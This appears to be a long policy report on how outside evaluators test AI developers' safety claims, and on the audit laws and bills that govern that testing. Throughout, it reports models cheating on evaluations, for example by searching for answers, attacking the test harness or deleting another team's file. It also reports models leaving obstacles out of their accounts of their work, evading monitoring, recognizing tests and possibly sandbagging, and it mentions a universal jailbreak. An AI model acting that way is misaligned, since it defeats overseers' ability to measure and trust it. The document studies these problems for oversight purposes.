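| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.24 | – |

METR's score for the older model was more than double Anthropic's score for the newer one. The difference between the two testers' scores was ten times the difference between the two models' scores. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap isn't evidence of a false report. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's scores would have underestimated both models.

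The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. As an illustration, a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts.

Whether the single-attempt or the eight-attempt score is fairer depends on the danger. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, and so can let the model try eight times and use any attempt that succeeds. A novice trying to make a biological weapon may not be able to tell which of eight sets of instructions is right, so the single-attempt score is more relevant.

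Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that developers didn't explain why their results meant that a model was safe. OpenAI reported that o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. It still concluded that the model had not quite reached the dangerous level, and didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic said in its report on an earlier model that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. It used the test again in its next report but did not repeat the warning.

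These three companies were among the more open developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes their reports from that spring as comparatively detailed. Meta, by contrast, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but didn't share the results.

Stein-Perlman admitted to picking the worst examples of elicitation, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. One reader also objected that the tests were too easy because they required little long-term memory, so a model could score well and still be of little use in a real project. This is a fair reason to think that high scores can overstate the danger, but it concerns whether the tests are valid. A developer that relies on this argument should make it openly instead of reporting a low score from a weak setup.

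### Below-threshold claims in 2026

Developers' reports are now much longer, but they still draw the same complaint. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. It based this partly on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

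The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold. Unless the developer specifies this in advance, an outside tester who gets a different number can't tell whether it refutes the developer's claim.

Mowshowitz disputed another of Anthropic's decisions, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. This estimate doesn't directly contradict a test result, because it covers a whole company's work, not one model's score. Anthropic and its critics may largely agree about how useful the model is and disagree about where the threshold should be.

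OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November 2026, offers the most direct comparison, since several outside groups tested it in the same areas as OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the results:

| Subject | OpenAI's results | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Little change from GPT-6 Astra, with slightly lower scores on some tests | Sequitur Research found large improvements; SecureBio found some improvements and some declines; two experts found the model weak at devising threats |
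| Hacking | One of the two most capable models OpenAI has released | The AI Security Institute placed it among the leading models; the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra |

Sequitur's result is the one that should concern OpenAI, because it suggests that the company's own biology tests missed an improvement in the model. But the outside groups disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with OpenAI. The groups used different tests, and a model can easily get better at one part of biology and worse at another.

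The disagreement had little practical effect because OpenAI had already decided that the model met its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry and its top threshold, "Critical", for hacking. A similar disagreement would matter more if OpenAI later claimed that a model was below "Critical" in biology, a threshold the company says it has begun preparing to cross.

No outside test in these cases from 2024 to 2026 showed that a developer had invented a number. That is somewhat reassuring, but outside tests are poor at detecting selective submission. A developer could run an evaluation in five ways and publish the lowest score, and a tester who got a higher one would attribute the gap to another difference in settings.

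### Safeguards and conduct

Outsiders have had more success against safeguards. The AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that got the model to help with the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI acknowledges that a test with simple attacks supports only a claim about simple attacks. Developers therefore need to let experts attack their safeguards before claiming that the safeguards will stop experts.

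The security company Gray Swan now publishes the same tests for many developers' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its results for three models released in November include:

| Model | Chance that one attempt breaks the chemical safeguards | Chance that one attempt breaks the biological safeguards | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
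|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to its two models after its own tests showed that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The low success rates fit that claim, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 25 attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

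The cheating test puts models in 25 situations where they could take a forbidden shortcut. In one, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least of the 20 models tested. This result is consistent with OpenAI's report that the model did about as well as its predecessor on most tests of conduct.

Small differences between models mean little in these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Chance could explain much of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, but not the gap between Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private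 evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a financial interest in keeping them as customers.

Other outside tests give quite different rates for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% rate on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark.

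The rates of 4.1%, 11% and 30% can all be correct, because the tests tempt models to cheat in different ways. All three tests put Opus 5.5 among the models that cheat least, so their results agree more on which models are more honest than on how often a model cheats. A developer that reports a rate of 5% isn't necessarily wrong if an outsider measures 30%, but it can't present the 5% as the rate customers will see.

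A model that behaves well in one respect may not in another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on Gray Swan's tasks, but according to the system card that Mowshowitz reviewed, OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

### Models that cheat on the retest

A retest can also overstate what a model can do, because models sometimes score points without doing the task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it appeared to have solved. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

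The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the testing system instead of the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

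When asked afterward, the models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute's staff therefore read its test records by hand before publishing a result, which is slow. According to Forkast, cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any public model it had tested before.

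A model that cheats on a test can look more capable than it is, which can make a developer's true claim that the model falls below a capability threshold look false. If an outside tester reports that a model can break into a network, the developer can fairly ask whether the model did so or found the answer in a file. Tuning a test setup to particular tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is, so testers shouldn't practice on the tasks they later use for scoring. The AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason.

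### Models that recognize a test

An AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. The model may then behave better than it would with a real user. It could also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Peralice measured, in one test environment, whether telling a model that it was being tested changed how often it cheated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs when the instructions said that the exercise was a test of behavior, and in 34% when they didn't. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, at 53% with the line and 57% without it. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single environment is limited evidence. But the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't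 suspect a test, because it could have suspected one in some of those runs anyway.

Anthropic has checked whether its models recognize its tests of conduct as tests. It examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. In 43% of the test conversations, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, readers can't correct the published results for the effect.

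The evidence on deliberate underperformance is more mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by letting it learn that a high score could lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its behavior was being tested, compared with none in the versions without that threat. The model may have been honest, or it may have worked out which behavior Apollo was looking for.

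Models can also misjudge a test's purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's guesses were completely wrong in about 70% of samples, according to Forkast. These errors make its attempts to game a test less effective, but they also make the results harder to interpret.

A model that recognizes the developer's test may recognize an outsider's too, so an outside test isn't necessarily more reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. That makes the model's 0.8% cheating rate less reassuring, although nobody has shown that test recognition explains the rate. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that tests of conduct are less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because models may recognize them and partly because testers may not elicit the models' full ability. If so, a developer and an outsider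 could get the same result and both be wrong.

### Models that change after the test

Developers keep changing their models until release, and often afterward. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gives outside testers early versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards. This lets testers find problems before release, but their results may not apply to the final version. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger than the one Anthropic released. METR's scores could therefore be higher than the released model would get, even if METR made no mistakes.

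Changes after release can have the opposite effect. A developer may connect the model to new tools or let customers train it further, and outsiders may build better harnesses for it. A claim that the model is below a threshold can therefore be true in January and false by June, even if the model hasn't changed. An update that users never notice can also weaken or strengthen safeguards.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". They suggest that each finding should be published with the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse when those conditions change. A comparison of a developer's result with an outside one should give the version, date, harness and budget for both. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a gap between the results comes from a mistake or from testing two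 different products.

### Results that didn't suit the developers

Developers sometimes disclose unfavorable results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz says the change solved part of the problem. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

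This is some evidence that internal tests are not only for show, because the results were unflattering and OpenAI acted on at least one of them. OpenAI also declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which none of its previously released models had done. Anthropic published the 43% figure that its critics now quote.

But readers can't tell from published results how many unwelcome ones developers left out. A developer that claims its model is below a threshold can also avoid finding an unwelcome result by not testing hard enough, and then it has nothing to disclose.

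## What outside evaluators of AI may see, and what the law requires

To find out how hard a developer tested its model, an outside evaluator must see more than a customer does. For now, developers mostly decide how much to show. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually set the terms in private contracts and can influence when outsiders test, what the tests cover and what the outsiders publish.

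### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

AI developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't spell out what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a definition that covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and uses its computing power.

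| What the evaluator gets | Claims it can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the released model | How well the product works; whether its safeguards stop ordinary attacks | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Use of the model before release, with safeguards off | Whether a low capability score survives better tools and more attempts | Whether the model is holding back |
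| The model's internals, and permission to train it further | Whether the model is holding back or recognizes tests | Which tests the developer ran and left out |
| Test and training records | Whether scores match the original runs; whether test questions got into the training data | Anything nobody recorded |
| Interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its own rules in practice | Anything staff don't know or won't tell |

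The developer in the earlier example reports a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks and has promised stronger safeguards at 50%. An evaluator with only the public product can do little to check this claim. The safeguards may make the model refuse the tasks, so a low score would be weak evidence of low ability. Limits on customers' use may also leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. And the evaluator could find a dangerous ability only after the model was already on sale.

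With *black-box* access, the evaluator can send the model prompts before release and read its answers, but can't inspect its internal workings. This is still useful if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, because the evaluator can then try better tools and more attempts than the developer did.

*Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities help evaluators measure rare behavior. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is even if it never appears.

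*White-box* access is full access to a model, including permission to train it further. Extra training on hacking tasks may reveal an ability that prompts didn't, even one the model was hiding. The evaluator could also repeat Anthropic's analysis of how often its models treat a conversation as a test.

But even with full access to the model, an evaluator can't tell whether the developer submitted only some of its tests, because a model carries no record of the tests run on it. The evaluator needs the company's records for that. Every test uses computing power, so an evaluator could compare usage logs with the list of reported tests, much as PIP's certifier could have compared gel invoices with the number of implants sold.

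Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels and match each level to a phrase in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
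| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

The matching is the researchers' own, unofficial reading of the Code. If that reading is right, a developer can show an evaluator very little and still claim to follow best practice.

Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The institute had said that its most thorough tests could take several weeks, so it could not have run them in that time even with full access to the model.

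Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees next-word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and one with an unrestricted version could use it for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also run many of the deeper tests without holding a copy of the model, by sending instructions to the developer's computers.

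### How much confidence an audit can give

An evaluator who sees everything for two days may still learn little. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly covers one system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point |
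| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best audits available in early 2026 could not rule out that a developer was lying about something important, partly because there are few independent records. A financial auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, but an AI developer often produces all the evidence about its tests itself. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer could confirm how much computing the developer used, but not what it was for.

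### Two checks that need no retest

*Reading transcripts* is the cheaper check. A transcript records what the testers told the model, every tool it used and every answer it gave, and sometimes its written reasoning. It can show why a model got a low score. Suppose the model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and a reader goes through the 60 failures and finds this:

- in 15, the model was still making progress when its computing budget ran out
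- in 10, it refused to try
- in 5, a tool was broken
- in 30, it tried properly and failed

The reported score of 40% is correct, but the model's ability under better conditions could be from 40% to 70%. The transcripts therefore don't support a claim that the model's ability is below 50%. Transcripts can also show that a score is too high because the model cheated, as METR found with GPT-5.4.

The evaluator, not the developer, has to choose which transcripts to read. Even then, the developer could edit the transcripts or leave out whole runs, and the evaluator couldn't easily tell.

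*Attested evaluation* is meant to solve that problem. It uses a chip with a protected area, called a secure enclave, which even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter while it runs. The process works like this:

1. The developer puts its model into the enclave, and the evaluator supplies the test questions and the grading program.
2. The chip calculates a *hash* of each file, a short code that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too.
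3. The test runs inside the enclave and produces a score.
4. The chip signs the score and the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hashes against those of the agreed files.

The evaluator doesn't see the model but gets a score that the developer can't secretly change. The questions can also be hidden from the developer, so that it can't train the model on them. If the evaluator encrypts the questions and releases the key separately for each run, it knows how many times the developer ran the test. That would prevent the developer from submitting only its favorable results on this test, but not on others that it runs elsewhere.

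The signature doesn't prove that the test was good. If the agreed setup has poor tools and allows only one attempt, the chip will still sign the resulting score of 40%. To confirm that customers get the same model, the evaluator also has to check the hash on the computers that serve them.

Attestation isn't ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to run. In 2025 researchers also showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract an enclave's signing keys. Developers or their cloud suppliers usually have that access.

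### Following a framework and reporting true results

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed every rule in its own safety framework without learning whether its test results are true. For example, if the framework requires only one attempt per hacking task, an auditor checking compliance will find nothing wrong with a reported score of 40%.

To learn whether the 40% is true, someone has to read the transcripts, regrade the answers or run the test again. And even if the figure is true, one attempt per task may be a poor test of the danger, which is a fault in the framework itself. Existing laws do much more to make developers publish frameworks and results than to make anyone outside the company check them:

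| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required; the attorney general can sue over false statements |
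| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | A new state office oversees developers; the attorney general can sue |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | A bill in committee | Yearly compliance audits, and licensed assessors for the largest developers |

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

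New York's law is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats frameworks and system cards as already required in both states and argues that developers should also have to hire independent evaluators. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill, SB 315, in May 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

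The EU can impose much larger penalties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading answers to a formal request or refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. A fine that large is a serious deterrent if the Commission is likely to detect a false claim, but the Commission has had only a few months to use these powers.

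Two exceptions weaken the Code's requirement for outside evaluators. A developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer no reason to help the field grow.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

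| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish risk assessments and their results for each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
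| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

A large developer's yearly auditor checks compliance and must report whether the developer substantially followed its own framework, where it didn't, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor doesn't need a license. The developer can pay the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

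The developer must give this auditor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. But for security the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read everything at the developer's offices. An auditor could still check whether a committee met under those limits, but would find it hard to regrade thousands of test answers unless it could bring its own software to those offices.

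An IVO has the broader job of assessing whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO gets unredacted material on request, and must disclose in its report any important limit on what it could see.

The bill sets several deadlines:

- An IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.
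- The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has 7 days to judge whether that is enough.
- If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must file a new report within 7 days of reaching that conclusion.
- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists maximum penalties of $10 million per violation per day for defying such an order and $1 million per violation per day for most other violations. A company that barely qualifies for the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, so a $1 million daily fine would hurt it, but several developers in that tier are far larger.

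Under these deadlines, the first report could arrive more than two years after the law passed. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to license an IVO, after which developers would have up to a year to retain one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But it wanted Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

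The bill's audit and assessment rules don't clearly require anyone to confirm a developer's test results. Developers may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in the report they publish with each model. A developer that scored 60% with good tools but published only the 40% it scored with poor ones might break this rule. But the government would have to prove that the developer did so knowingly, which is hard without the developer's records. A developer that never tried good tools would have no higher score to leave out.

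An IVO could fill this gap. To get a license, it has to submit its proposed tests and methods, and the government can set minimum requirements for assessments. These could include rerunning some of the developer's tests. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The extra assessment checks the IVO's work, especially if a different IVO carries it out.

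An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives it a reason to be strict, but other provisions are more lenient. An IVO that lies in a report breaks the law, but the section that sets fines for developers sets none for IVOs. People harmed by a model could sue the IVO that assessed it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

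The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. By September it had six sponsors and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

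The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements. In November Trahan published a summary, but not the text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

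### Government testing institutes

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator couldn't get. The main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Both have mostly tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. A developer can end such an agreement or allow less time for testing, so an institute that depends on these agreements still has some reason to avoid a quarrel.

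An early draft of the American bill would have given CAISI more power by having it license IVOs and receive their audits, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July version gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead. Either arrangement could work if the licensing office has staff who can run the tests themselves.

### Who should license and pay the evaluators

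The idea of IVOs comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and let licensed private bodies compete to find the best ways of measuring it. Private bodies can change their methods faster than an agency can change its rules, which is an advantage when models improve every few months. But developers choose which IVO to use, so unless the government checks the IVOs' work, the one with the easiest test may attract the most developers, as with factory auditors in Gujarat before the trial there.

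OpenAI supports part of this program. It has published advice on how outsiders should evaluate models, and in 2026 it proposed a national framework with duties for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan to override state laws is much more detailed than its plans for thresholds, measurements and the bodies that would assess developers. Although a company can reasonably leave lawmakers to design the bodies that would assess it, it is less reasonable to ask them to override state laws before those bodies exist.

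Anthropic's position changed quickly. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would not need a license, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Registration lets the government know who the evaluators are, but licensing also lets it keep out bad ones and threaten the rest with losing their business.

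Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, especially on the power to write rules and to shut down a model. But he said it gave auditors better access to information and made clear that they would work continuously, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's draft bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The government would have needed a court order to stop one, although in June 2026 it had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock saw a case for weaker emergency powers if a president might use them against a company he disliked.

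Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On November 30 its chief executive, Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with compulsory testing and evaluators who work inside the company. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

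Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that these embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic has already begun working with some. Evaluators who are present when staff run a test can notice if a result later disappears, unlike those who arrive afterward. But after sharing an office with a company's staff for a year, an evaluator may come to share their views. Rotating evaluators would help, and the EU already requires rotation for lead auditors of medical device makers.

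Industry critics worry about cost and vague standards. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers also warned that conflicting state rules could burden smaller businesses.

His point about definitions is strong. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. Cost is a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act. A $10 million assessment would be 0.1% of the $10 billion a company must have spent on AI to reach the top tier.

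Critics who fear capture focus on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, told the same panel that Utah is considering how to prevent conflicts of interest if it makes audits compulsory. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of these questions about IVOs to the licensing rules, but it would have GAO report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

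The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse to address evaluators' dependence on the developers that pay them. If such a body collected the fees and assigned the evaluators, it would combine two of the remedies from the Gujarat trial. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could use a similar fee to pay evaluators. Random assignment would be harder, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they would repeatedly evaluate the same five or so developers.

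## Choosing which AI claims to retest

A system card can contain dozens of claims, and an outside evaluator usually has the time and money to retest only some of them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, evaluators sometimes rerun a whole set of tests, but more often rerun only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

A developer can exploit the last part of this rule. If its model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, the result is close enough to prompt a retest. If the developer tests the same model so weakly that it scores 20%, the result looks safe, and the evaluator may spend the time elsewhere. Under a better rule, the evaluator would also consider how likely the claim is to be false, how much harm a false claim would do and what a retest would cost.

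### Ranking six claims

Suppose a developer publishes a system card with these six claims:

| Claim | Harm if false | Would users notice? | Access a retest needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding:* solves 80% of a standard set of tasks | Low | Yes, within days | Public product |
| *Factual error:* gets 5% of factual questions wrong | Moderate | Sometimes | Public product |
| *Biology:* gives novices too little help with biological weapons to cross the threshold | Extreme | No | Model without safeguards; a laboratory for a full test |
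| *Hacking:* solves 40% of tasks, below the threshold of 50% | Very high | No | Model without safeguards, and a large computing budget |
| *Misuse:* blocks 99% of experts' attempts to get forbidden help | Very high | No | Public product, but details of the safeguards help |
| *Misbehavior:* breaks the rules in 2% of agent tasks | Moderate | Sometimes | Public product, but the developer's transcripts help |

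One way to rank them is by how much risk a retest would expose:

harm if false × chance that the claim is false × chance that a retest exposes it

As in EPA's rule for pesticides, the harm counts for less if users would notice the failure themselves. The numbers below are guesses that illustrate the method, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones:

| Claim | Harm points | Chance it is false | Chance a retest exposes it | Risk exposed | Cost of retest |
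|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50 | 40% | 80% | 16 | $100,000 |
| Misuse | 50 | 30% | 80% | 12 | $100,000 |
| Biology | 100 | 10% | 30% | 3 | $60,000 |
| Misbehavior | 10 | 40% | 60% | 2.4 | $40,000 |
| Factual error | 5 | 20% | 90% | 0.9 | $1,000 |
| Coding | 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | $1,000 |

The hacking claim comes first because the developer gains from a low score, and a bigger computing budget could easily push that score over the threshold. The biology claim would do the most harm if it were false, but it ranks third because it is less likely to be false than the two above it and an evaluator can only partly check it before release.

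The misbehavior claim is hard to retest for a different reason. Evaluators often use software to scan a model's transcripts for bad behavior. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that such software can follow its rules correctly and still give a misleading picture of what the model did. That study used only two artificial tasks, in arithmetic and chemistry. But OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misbehavior.

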